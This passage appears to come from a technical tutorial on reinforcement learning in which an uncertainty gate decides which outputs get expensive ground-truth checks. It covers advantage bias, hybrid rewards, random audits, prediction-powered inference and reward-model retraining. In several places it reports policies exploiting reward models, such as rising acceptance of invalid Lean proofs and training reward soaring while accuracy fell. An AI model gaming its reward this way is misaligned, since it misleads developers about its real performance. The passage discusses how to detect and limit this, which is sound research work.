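Even if the reward model predicts the probability of a correct answer, and so uses the same range as the check, dividing by the spread of the rewards can bias the update for or against checked answers. Suppose eight answers to one prompt each have a predicted 80% chance of being correct, and the gate checks two of them. If all eight are correct, the checked answers get 1 and the others keep 0.8, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the checked answers get 0, and the advantages are −1.73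 and 0.58. If the reward model is calibrated so that the answers are all correct for 80% of such prompts and all wrong for the other 20%, the checked answers have an average advantage of about 1.04, although they are no better than the unchecked ones. Without the division, their average advantage would be zero. The update therefore teaches the policy to produce outputs that trigger the gate. For answers with a predicted 20% chance of being correct, the effect is reversed.

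The two scorers also make different kinds of error, and the ground-truth check isn't always better. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) tested several rule-based checkers on 750 responses to math problems with hard-to-verify answers. The strictest checker accepted 10.1% of the correct responses, and the best accepted 68.4%. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7%, but about a third of the responses it accepted were wrong. If a gate sent uncertain responses to the strictest checker, most of the correct ones would get a reward of 0, while similar unchecked responses would keep high predicted rewards.

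Even small scoring differences can change an update's direction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, took groups of responses from a GRPO run and had the same AI grader score each group twice. The updates from the two scorings sometimes pointed in opposing directions. Similar shifts in the advantages had different effects at different points in training, because an update also depends on the gradient of each response. These differences came from one grader's randomness, and two different scorers would probably disagree more.

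*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) recomputes the advantages under different verifiers and counts how many change sign. A developer can use the same method to measure how mixing checked and unchecked rewards affects the update. This requires checking every output in about 50 groups, then counting how many advantages differ in sign between the gate's mixed rewards and the checks alone. The share of groups with at least one changed sign is also worth recording.

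### Putting both scores on one scale

One remedy is to convert the reward model's scores to the scale of the check. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) standardizes each evaluator's scores by subtracting a mean and dividing by a scale factor, using calibration data kept separate from training and final evaluation. Standardizing is suitable only if equal differences in score represent equal differences in quality. Otherwise the conversion has to be learned against a common target, for example with isotonic calibration, which fits the best non-decreasing curve. Converting scores to ranks isn't enough, because the gap between two ranks doesn't show how much quality differs.

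With a gate, the natural target for calibration is the result of the ground-truth check. If 70% of the calibration outputs that score near 5 pass the check, a score of 5 becomes 0.7. The developer should fit the calibration curve on outputs with low dropout variance, because the update will use the reward model's predictions for those outputs.

A single curve can't correct the arbitrary offset that reward models trained on comparisons can have for each prompt. A common scale also doesn't solve the problem of the eight answers, because their predictions were already calibrated. Not dividing by the spread removes that problem on average.

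Tao and colleagues combined the two scales differently. They had both a rule-based verdict and a reward-model score for every output, and found that naive blending of the two tended to destabilize training. In their method, HERO, the verdict determines the range of the reward and the score determines the position within it:

$$\text{reward} = v + \alpha\left(2\,\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}-1\right).$$

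Here $v$ is the verdict (0 or 1), $s$ is the reward model's score, and the minimum and maximum are taken over outputs in the group with the same verdict. The full method allows a different $\alpha$ for each verdict. With $\alpha=0.1$ for both, incorrect answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and correct ones get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. On hard-to-verify test problems, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 66.3 when trained with the full method, 57.1 with verdicts alone, and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

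HERO requires a ground-truth check on every output, so it doesn't reduce the number of checks. A developer could borrow its fixed ranges and cap the reward model's predictions so that no unchecked output scores higher than one verified as correct. But the cap would favor correct answers that happened to be checked over correct answers that weren't.

### Checking whole groups or comparing pairs

If the gate checks either every output in a group or none, all the advantages within a group come from one scorer. However, if each output independently had a 10% chance of exceeding the uncertainty threshold, 81% of groups of 16 would contain at least one such output, and checking all those groups would undo most of the reduction in ground-truth checks. The gate therefore needs a measure of uncertainty for the whole group, such as the average variance of the outputs' relative scores, and a threshold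 that only a small share of groups exceed.

Some of these checks produce no learning signal, because a group whose verdicts are all the same has zero advantages. If each of 16 answers independently has a 90% chance of being correct, 19% of groups have identical verdicts. The share is probably higher in practice, since some prompts are very easy for the policy and others very hard. It makes sense to prioritize groups in which the reward model predicts both correct and incorrect answers.

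Another option is to score pairs of outputs. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, start from the fact that an RLOO advantage is an average of differences:

$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j),$$

where $K$ is the size of the group. Each difference can come from a different scorer. Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a stronger AI judge decides whether the first response is better, worse or tied. The uncertainty comes from an SNGP, not dropout. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number of random pairs, both for the accuracy of the preferences and for the trained policy.

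Working with differences removes each prompt's arbitrary offset and limits how many advantages an error affects. If one difference changes by $\delta$, two advantages change by $\delta/(K-1)$ in opposite directions and the rest stay the same. The judge's results still have to be put on the reward model's scale, because the judge only picks a winner. Xu and colleagues convert its choice into a score that represents high confidence, and the size of that score determines how much a judged win counts.

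Pairwise comparisons work well with human raters and AI judges because both can compare two responses directly. They are less useful with a proof checker or a test run, which evaluates one output at a time, so replacing a predicted difference with a true one takes two checks. A group of 16 outputs contains 120 pairs.

### A training run that mixed proof checks with predictions

In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues at EPFL (2026) mixed true and predicted verdicts throughout a training run. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy to write proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Each training step produced eight attempts at each of 128 problems. With 64 Lean processes and a limit of 60 seconds per proof, scoring the 1,024 attempts took about 420 seconds. Generating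 the attempts and updating the policy took another 630 seconds.

Their reward model consists of two language models trained on 4.84 million programs labeled by Lean. The first outputs "true" or "false", and the second predicts the messages that Lean would print. The combined model accepts a proof only if the first outputs "true" and the second predicts no error. Its verdicts matched Lean's on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs from three publicly available provers.

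In the hybrid runs, Lean and the reward model started scoring each batch at the same time. The reward model finished after 90 seconds on average, when about 43% of the proofs had a Lean verdict. The system kept those verdicts, cancelled the unfinished checks and used the reward model's predictions for the remaining proofs. Proofs whose checks were slow or started late therefore got predicted rewards instead of true ones. Both scorers gave only yes-or-no answers, so their rewards were on the same scale.

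The hybrid rewards shortened a training step by 31%, from about 1,050 seconds to 720. The table shows the share of 488 test problems that each policy solved with one attempt (pass@1) and with 32 attempts (pass@32), after one pass through the training problems. Lean checked all the final proofs.

| Source of rewards | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
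| Lean only, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Hybrid | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Hybrid, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% | not reported |
| Lean only, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Predictions only | 59.0% | 70.7% | not reported |

The hybrid runs did about as well as the full Lean run and better than either of their components alone. Compared with the hybrid runs, pass@1 was 2.6 points lower with only a shorter Lean time limit and 3.2 points lower without Lean. Each row outside the hybrid condition is a single training run, so the differences of about a point in pass@32 may well be due to chance.

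The predictions also helped with proofs that Lean failed to finish checking. Milikic and colleagues took 870 proofs that had exceeded the 60-second limit and gave each up to 600 seconds. Lean finished checking 797 of them, and 463 (58.1%) were valid. The reward model had accepted 80.1% of those valid proofs. A time limit therefore biases rewards against proofs that are correct but slow to check. This effect was small at 60 seconds, because only 3.5% of attempts timed out, but it was presumably larger at 13 seconds.

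The share of invalid proofs that the reward model accepted rose during training, from 17.8% at step 25 to 25.7% at step 125 and 28.9% at step 250. This run continued beyond the checkpoint in the table. The share of proofs with a Lean verdict stayed at 43% to 44%, so the policy does not appear to have learned to avoid checks by writing slower proofs. The same arrangement failed with weaker reward models. A hybrid run that used only the true/false model reached 57.6%, and one with a 395-million-parameter classifier fell to 48.4%, below the starting policy. By step 250, that classifier accepted 99.6% of invalid proofs.

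The experiment doesn't show whether elapsed time is a good way to choose what to check, because no run checked a random 43% of proofs or the most uncertain 43%. A dropout gate could use the same 90 seconds but put the highest-variance proofs at the front of Lean's queue. However, Lean would be idle while the gate scored the proofs.

### Random audits and the corrected reward

All of these arrangements leave confident errors in the update. The developer can find some of them with a *random audit*, which runs the ground-truth check on a small random share of the outputs that the gate passed.

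Because the developer knows the chance of an audit, the results can in principle correct all the rewards on average. Let $\hat r$ be the predicted reward, $r$ the result of the check, $q$ the chance of a check, and $I$ a variable that equals 1 if the check happened and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

$$\tilde r = \hat r + \frac{I}{q}\,(r-\hat r).$$

For an output that the gate always checks, $q=1$ and the formula returns the true reward. For any other output, the average value of $I$ is $q$, so

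$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \hat r + \frac{q}{q}\,(r-\hat r) = r.$$

The corrected reward is therefore unbiased no matter how poor the prediction is, provided that $q$, the output's chance of being checked, is above zero.

The price is variance. Since $I$ has variance $q(1-q)$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r) = \frac{q(1-q)}{q^2}\,(r-\hat r)^2 = \left(\frac1q-1\right)(r-\hat r)^2.$$

At $q=0.02$, a reward model error of 1 adds 49 to the variance of the reward. If the model gives 1 to a wrong answer that deserves 0, the reward stays at 1 in the 49 cases out of 50 without an audit. In the remaining case, the audit changes it to $1+50\times(0-1)=-49$. The rewards average to the correct value of 0, although none of them is close to it.

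GRPO also does not preserve the average. In a group of 16 where the other 15 outputs have a reward of 1, an output with a reward of −49 gets an advantage of −3.87. It would get the same advantage with a reward of 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the factor of 50. RLOO preserves the average because its advantages are linear in the rewards. In this group, however, the single audit results in an advantage of −50 for the wrong answer and 3.3 for each of the other 15 outputs, regardless of their quality.

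For individual rewards, it is usually better to replace the predicted reward for the audited output with the true result and accept that most confident errors will remain. The audits are more useful for measuring how common those errors are than for correcting them.

### What a few hundred audits can show

If a share $p$ of the passed outputs have wrong rewards, the chance that $n$ audits find no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

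$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no errors in 300 audits, the upper bound is 1.0%. With three errors, it is about 2.6%, although the observed rate is 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 audits without an error.

If each step produces 1,024 outputs and the gate passes 70% of them, auditing 2% of the passed outputs gives about 14 audits per step, so collecting 300 audits takes 21 steps. The bound then applies to the average error rate over those steps, not to the latest policy's error rate. If 1% of passed outputs start to exploit a new flaw in the reward model, the audits in any one step have only a 13% chance of catching any of these outputs.

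Audits can also estimate the policy's average true reward. Statisticians call the general method *prediction-powered inference*: a small labeled sample corrects the average of many predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}}\hat r_j+\frac1L\sum_{\text{labeled}}\big(r_j-\lambda\hat r_j\big),$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled outputs. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the predictions, and a well-chosen $\lambda$ makes the variance no higher than with the labels alone. Here the labeled outputs must be a random sample, so checks that the gate triggered don't qualify.

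*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) removes that restriction by letting the chance of a check vary with the model's uncertainty. It averages the same corrected values $\tilde r$ as above, and shows that the estimate is most precise when the chance of a check is proportional to the typical size of the error. The predictions and the checking rule may also change as labels arrive, as long as the chance of checking each output depends only on earlier results. Retraining the reward model during the run therefore does not invalidate the correction.

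A gate with a hard threshold is far from this ideal. Suppose the reward model gives the wrong reward to 40% of 200 high-uncertainty outputs and 2.5% of 800 low-uncertainty ones, and every error has size 1. The table compares three ways to allocate an average of 216 checks.

| Rule | Chance of a check, uncertain outputs | Chance of a check, confident outputs | Wrong rewards found | Standard error of the average reward |
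|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate plus 2% audits | 100% | 2% | 80 | 0.031 |
| Same chance for all | 21.6% | 21.6% | 22 | 0.019 |
| Proportional to typical error | 54% | 13.5% | 46 | 0.014 |

The gate finds more of the wrong rewards than any other method, but its estimate of the average reward is the least precise, less precise even than random checking, because its few audits have to represent all the errors among the 800 confident outputs. A developer who wants both accurate rewards and a reliable measure of progress should audit more than a small share of the confident outputs.

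The risk is greater when the uncertainty estimates are poor, as dropout variances may be. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a prediction model trained on few examples. Choosing people to survey by the model's uncertainty gave noisier estimates than choosing them at random, because some people had a very small chance of selection and a large prediction error. The remedy is to mix the two rules:

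$$q(x) = (1-\tau)\,q_{\text{uncertainty}}(x)+\tau\,q_{\text{uniform}}.$$

Zrnic and Candès use $\tau=0.5$ by default when labels arrive one at a time. Li and colleagues instead estimate the best mixture from the model's errors and allow for mistakes in that estimate. In large samples, a correctly estimated mixture gives estimates at least as precise as those from either rule alone.

### The same correction in robot training

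The correction can also work inside a policy update if the cheap and expensive signals agree closely enough. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, combine a few trials in an expensive environment with many in a crude simulator. They build on the estimator

$$Z = X_{\text{expensive}}+c\,\big(X_{\text{cheap}}-\mu_{\text{cheap}}\big),$$

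where each $X$ is a quantity used to compute the gradient, and $\mu_{\text{cheap}}$ is the average from many simulated trials. The term in parentheses averages zero, so a bias in the simulator doesn't bias $Z$. With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ of its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two signals. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but one of 0.5 removes only 25%.

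On a real robot arm, the correlation was only about 0.17 when comparing individual moments, because events such as grasping happened at different times in the simulator than on the arm. Comparing whole episodes raised it to about 0.6. A poorly estimated $c$ can make the result noisier than using the expensive data alone, so the method tracks its uncertainty and sets $c$ to zero when the evidence for the correction is weak. The practical version also allows some bias to keep the correlation high.

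On the hardest simulated task, with the smallest budgets, the method matched ordinary training that had 16 times as much hard-to-collect data. The easily collected data came from a simulator rather than a reward model, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The fallback rule would be just as useful with audits, because a correction based on a few dozen results can easily be misleading.

### Keeping part of every group unpredicted

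For an AI agent that takes dozens of actions per task, producing the output can take more work than checking it. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) therefore stop some attempts early and reward them with a prediction. Their model, Precog-RM, represents the actions and responses so far as a point in space. It compares that point with the average positions of earlier successes and failures on the same task, and converts the two distances into a probability of success. If the probability rises above a threshold $\theta$ or falls below $1-\theta$, the attempt ends and gets the predicted outcome as its reward. All other attempts run to the end and get their true reward. This method uses the model's confidence to decide which attempts to stop, but it doesn't use dropout.

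An 8-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on simulated customer service tasks, with 16 attempts per group. In some runs, the first four attempts in each group always ran to the end. The predictor learned each task from earlier attempts in the same run ("rolling") or from attempts another model had produced beforehand ("prepared"). Each result is an average over three runs. Before training, the model solved 20.8% of the test tasks.

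| Earlier attempts | $\theta$ | Attempts always completed | Compute saved | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | – | 16 | – | 35.0% |
| Rolling | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Rolling | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Rolling | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Rolling | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% |
| Prepared | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Prepared | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Only the most cautious setting saved compute without lowering the average result. The setting that saved 47.3% of compute kept 78% of the improvement from ordinary training, and the one that saved 63.0% kept about half. The standard deviations across runs were 2 to 6 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. At $\theta=0.7$, completing four attempts per group had no visible benefit.

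Gill and colleagues also replayed the predictor on completed attempts to compare predicted and true rewards. At a threshold of 0.8, the predictions lowered the average reward of a group by 0.04, with an average absolute error of 0.16 to 0.18. They considered this bias small enough to train without a correction. But the errors on individual attempts can still be large, and they affect the advantages.

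The four completed attempts would make a correction practical. Attempts in a group are interchangeable, so each has a 25% chance of being among the four. If Precog-RM also recorded the prediction at which it would have stopped each of these four, the corrected reward could be used with $q=0.25$. An error of 1 would then add a variance of 3, compared with 49 for a 2% audit.

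## Retraining the reward model and interpreting the trigger rate

Retraining the reward model on the results of ground-truth checks should make it more accurate about the outputs that used to trigger those checks. If it also becomes more certain about those outputs, the trigger rate falls. But the rate can change for reasons unrelated to what the reward model has learned, so a developer who wants to use it to measure progress has to work out why it changed.

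### The retraining step

1. Save every checked output with its prompt, its result, its dropout variance and the chance it had of a check. That chance is 1 for outputs above the threshold and equals the audit rate for the rest.
2. Set aside about a fifth of the new results for testing. Split them by prompt, so that similar answers to one prompt don't end up in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new reward model on the remaining results together with the older labels.
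4. Score the test outputs with dropout on, and measure again how well the variance ranks the errors.
5. Refit the conversion from variance to error probability and reset the threshold.
6. Score one batch of the policy's outputs with both the old and the new reward model, and record both trigger rates.

The fourth step can fail even when the new model is more accurate. If the new model's variance no longer ranks its errors better than chance, the developer should keep the old model for the gate or rely on random audits until another retraining fixes this.

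### Labels from an unrepresentative sample

The new labels are an unrepresentative sample of the policy's outputs. With 1,024 outputs per step, a 10% trigger rate and audits of 2% of the rest, each step yields about 102 triggered checks and 18 audits, so 85% of the labels come from the most uncertain tenth of the outputs. If 40% of the uncertain outputs and 90% of the others are correct, then 85% of all outputs are correct, but only 48% of the labeled ones are. A reward model trained on those labels alone could greatly overestimate how often the policy fails.

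Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of a check restores the balance. In this example a triggered check counts once and an audit counts 50 times. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived similar weights for a developer who picks examples one at a time from a fixed pool. If the pool holds $N$ examples, the developer will label $M$ of them, and the $m$-th pick had probability $q$, then its loss gets the weight

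$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q}-1\right).$$

When 100 examples are labeled from a pool of 1,000, the first example picked has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. The weighted loss, like the corrected reward, is unbiased only if every example has some chance of selection, so the gate needs audits.

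Farquhar and colleagues found that unbiased weights helped in linear regression, where each label shifts the whole fitted line. The weights were often ineffective and sometimes harmful in large neural networks, where a label mostly affects predictions for similar inputs. They argue that the bias from active selection can act as a regularizer in these networks, partly offsetting overfitting.

Most reward models are large networks, so it makes sense to train without the sample weights first and use them for testing and calibration, where they matter more. Weights of 50 would also let a few dozen audits dominate the training loss.

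### Old labels and forgetting

Fine-tuning the reward model on only the newest labels takes the least compute, but it can damage scores that were already good. *FLoRA* (2025) calls this "catastrophic reward forgetting". In its example, a simulated robot had learned to close a drawer. After fine-tuning on a small set of new preferences, the reward model gave high rewards only in a narrow region of possible states and actions, and a policy trained on those rewards learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

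Forgetting can be severe in other networks too. In *RECALL* (2026), a robot policy fine-tuned only on newly collected data succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the training data also included the old examples. Even on the tasks the new data covered, the success rate was 0.4% without the old examples and 49.2% with them. These figures are for a policy, so they don't predict how much a reward model would forget.

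A small share of old data may be enough for nearly every training batch to include some. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that if a share $\lambda$ of training examples comes from old data, a batch of $N$ examples contains none of it with probability $(1-\lambda)^N$. For batches of 64, this probability is 53% when $\lambda$ is 1% and 0.1% when $\lambda$ is 10%.

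For reward models, the best evidence supports keeping all the labeled data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the full cycle of labeling, reward-model training and policy training four times. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labelers, comparing pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. In each round, the researchers also trained a new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, from the same starting point.

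Training on the labels from all rounds worked best. Training on a random sample of them, the same size as one round, worked slightly better than training on the latest round alone. Since these two methods used the same amount of data, most of the benefit of keeping all the labels probably came from having more of them, and only a little from their variety. Wolf and colleagues labeled every instruction, not just the uncertain ones, so their old data was more representative than the data a gate would collect.

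The true score improved in every round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not beat using the latest one.

### How often to retrain

Retraining has to come before the policy has exploited the reward model for long. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, policies that carried on from the previous round were hard to repair once they had overoptimized. With full continuation, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite new reward models. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was the most reliable approach, but it discards the policy's progress. A developer running a gate would normally want to continue training the current policy, and should save it often enough to be able to return to a version from before it overoptimized.

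*Cooper* (2025) shows how quickly training with a fixed reward model can go wrong. Around step 120, a language model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

Training a policy for longer than the reward model has been tested is also risky. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on reward functions corrected with human feedback, for more steps than the correction process had used. The extra training improved the policy in a pandemic simulation but made it worse in a glucose-monitoring task. The paper recommends keeping to the original number of steps. For a gate, this suggests that if the reward model has been reliable for 50 steps between retrainings,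 the developer shouldn't extend the interval to 500 without more audits.

At the other extreme, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) refits the reward model and retrains the policy after every label. It uses the result to pick a label that reduces uncertainty and concerns states from which high rewards are reachable. This is sensible when labels are extremely expensive and the models are small. In the example above, a gate on a language model produces about 120 labels per step, so retraining every 10 or 20 steps would add 1,200 or 2,400 labels at a time.

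Recent labels also have an advantage over old ones because they cover the current policy's outputs. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used language models as reward models and found that training them on the current policy's outputs worked better than training them on other outputs or prompting a larger model without training it.

### Why the trigger rate moves

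A simple model shows how sensitive the trigger rate is. Suppose the logarithm of the dropout standard deviation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold sends 10% of outputs to the ground-truth check. If every uncertainty is then multiplied by $k$ and the threshold stays the same, the new trigger rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{0.5}-1.28\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

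| Change | $k$ | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10% |
| New labels lower uncertainty by 20% | 0.8 | 4.2% |
| The policy then changes, and uncertainty rises by 40% | 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 | 14.6% |
| From the starting point, all scores double | 2 | 54% |
| From the starting point, the dropout rate of a linear head rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.5 | 32% |
| From the starting point, that rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.69 | 2.1% |

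The second and third rows show the changes a developer hopes to see in the trigger rate as the reward model learns from the checks and the policy moves on to less familiar outputs. Without the labels, the same policy change would have raised the rate to 27%, so a rate of 14.6% after several retrainings doesn't mean they were wasted.

Doubling all the scores doesn't change what the reward model has learned or how its outputs rank by uncertainty, but it makes the gate check more than five times as many of them. Scores can easily grow like this by accident. In a reward model trained on comparisons, doubling a correct two-point lead to four points lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. Once the model ranks most of its training pairs correctly, further training can therefore keep reducing the loss just by making the scores larger.

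Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived these effects for a network that adds up $K$ equal weights, each dropped with probability $p$. If the labels average $\bar y$, the dropout variance after training is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar y^{\,2}}{(K-Kp+p)^2}\;\approx\;\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\bar y^{\,2}}{K}.$$

The variance grows with the square of the predicted value and falls as the network gets wider. Like the earlier formula for a linear head, this one doesn't include the number of labels or the amount of noise in them. In their test with 500 weights and labels averaging 10, the formula predicted a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. The measured variances were 0.058 and 0.214 with low-noise labels, and 0.076 and 0.249 with much noisier ones. They attribute the differences from the formula to sampling noise.

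In larger networks with nonlinear layers, uncertainty also grew with the size of the output. The effect was strongest with dropout just before the last linear layer, so the paper suggests restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely. That would rule out head-only dropout, which takes less compute.

In one of their experiments, they trained a network on noisy labels whose average was the same for every input. When the last layer had a bias term, a constant added to the output, training stored the average there and set the weights to zero, so the dropout variance disappeared. A reward model's dropout variance may therefore depend on how far a score is from the model's bias term rather than from zero, and retraining can change that term.

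### Normalizing by the spread of the scores

Dividing the dropout standard deviation by the spread of the reward model's scores, and setting the threshold on that ratio, corrects for changes in score scale. If all the scores double, the standard deviation and the spread both double, so the trigger rate stays at 10%.

The spread should come from a fixed reference set, such as 500 stored outputs that the developer rescores after each retraining. The current batch's spread is a bad choice because it depends on the policy. If the policy's answers become more alike and the spread of their scores halves, the ratio doubles and the trigger rate rises to 54%, even though the reward model hasn't changed. For a reward model trained on comparisons, both parts of the ratio should use scores relative to the group's average, so that arbitrary offsets between prompts don't count as spread.

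This ratio does not correct for a change in the dropout rate. With a linear head, the developer can also divide by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With dropout throughout the network, no exact correction exists, so the simplest option is to keep the rate fixed for the whole run. Dividing by the average *uncertainty* on the reference set would remove the effect of the dropout rate, but it would also hide any real drop in uncertainty that the new labels caused.

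The timing of a change in the trigger rate helps separate the remaining causes. The reward model stays fixed between retrainings, so a lasting change during that period comes from the policy or the prompts. At a retraining, the developer scores the same batch with the old and new reward models, so any difference in the rate comes from the reward model. Small changes from step to step mean little because sampling noise can produce them. With 1,024 independent outputs, a 10% rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the outputs are instead 128 groups of eight very similar answers, the standard error can be as high as 2.7 points.

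### Learning the dropout rate

Normalization doesn't solve the deeper problem that, at a fixed dropout rate, more labels don't reliably reduce the variance. Concrete Dropout, the method of Gal and colleagues mentioned earlier, lets training choose the rate. For one layer with $K$ inputs and weight matrix $\mathbf M$, it minimizes a loss that, up to constants, has the form

$$\text{average prediction loss}+\frac1N\left[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert \mathbf M\rVert^2-K\,H(p)\right],$$

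where $N$ is the number of labels, $l$ sets the strength of the prior, and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the dropout mask. The entropy is highest at $p=0.5$, so this term pushes the dropout rate up toward one half. Accurate predictions are easier with less dropout, so the prediction loss pushes the rate down. As $N$ grows, the bracket counts for less and the learned rate falls. With a fixed rate, the network can't respond to new labels in this way.

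Learning $p$ by gradient descent requires one more trick, because an ordinary mask is either 0 or 1 and doesn't change smoothly with $p$. Gal and colleagues replace it with

$$\tilde z=\sigma\!\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant such as 0.1, and the network multiplies the unit by $1-\tilde z$. For $p=0.1$, a draw of $u=0.5$ makes $\tilde z$ almost exactly 0 and keeps the unit, while $u=0.95$ makes it 0.999 and drops the unit. The value exceeds one half whenever $u$ is above 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. Because $\tilde z$ changes smoothly with $p$, the gradient can adjust $p$ along with the weights.

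In a test on artificial data, the learned dropout rates started near 0.5 with 10 data points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty also fell. Gal and colleagues then repeated an experiment in which a policy learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, using a network that predicted the cart's movements. Earlier work had fixed the network's dropout rate at 0.1. With learned rates, the policy earned the same reward, and the network's uncertainty fell as it collected more episodes. The network was not a reward model and no gate depended on it, but a gate would also need uncertainty to fall as data accumulates.

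The method learns one dropout rate per layer and applies it to every output, which limits its usefulness for a gate. With dropout only on a linear head, thousands of new labels for short answers would make the reward model appear more certain about ten-page answers too. The loss also counts labels without regard to how much information they add. If a policy keeps producing nearly the same proof, a thousand labels for it lower the dropout rate about as much as labels for a thousand different proofs would.

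*Rate-In* (2024) adjusts dropout rates at prediction time, using a limit on how much information dropout may remove. On artificial data, it gave narrower and more stable intervals than a constant rate of 0.1. For a gate, the limit is another setting that must stay fixed for trigger rates to be comparable.

Ensembles can reduce uncertainty more selectively. Osband and colleagues add a different random function to each member of an ensemble and keep it fixed during training. Training makes the members agree where there is data, but their random functions make their predictions differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method matches exact Bayesian inference. A falling trigger rate would be easier to interpret with such an ensemble, but this requires training several networks.

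### Recorded histories

The best record of a gate's requests over time comes from a system that uses a Gaussian process. The closest work with dropout is by Shin and colleagues, who used it to choose which comparisons to label, but they chose from recorded behavior rather than from the outputs of a policy in training.

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a telephone system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge. After each call, a network summarized the conversation as 64 numbers, and a Gaussian process predicted the probability $P$ that the caller had found all the information they wanted. If $P$ was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the caller whether they had, used the answer as the reward and added it to the reward model's data. Otherwise it used the predicted outcome as the reward.

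The probability was $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the underlying score. A call with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma$ near zero has a 98% predicted chance of success and triggers no request. With $\sigma=2$, the chance falls to 81%, which triggers one. A call with $\mu$ near zero triggers a request however small $\sigma$ is, so the gate triggers requests for close cases as well as unfamiliar ones.

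Across three runs of 850 calls each, the system made 454 requests, or 17.8% of calls. Su and colleagues plot the running total, but part of the early decline in the request rate was built in, because they started with a rule that always requested a verdict and relaxed it to the final threshold over the first 50 calls. Even if all 50 of those calls led to requests in each run, the system still made requests on about 12.7% of the remaining 800.

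The policy trained this way did at least as well as one that used the caller's verdict every time. Over calls 500 to 850, callers reported success 90.9% of the time with the gate and 87.1% without it. Su and colleagues think the reward model helped by smoothing out careless verdicts.

However, almost all of the reward model's errors were failed calls that it mistook for successes. Of the 2,096 calls without a request, callers considered 204 to be failures, and the reward model recognized only 52% of them. It therefore rewarded about 98 failed calls as successes. The overall error rate was 4.7%, because nine in ten of these calls were successes. A developer should count the two kinds of error separately in the audits, since the total can be low even when the reward model misses half the failures.

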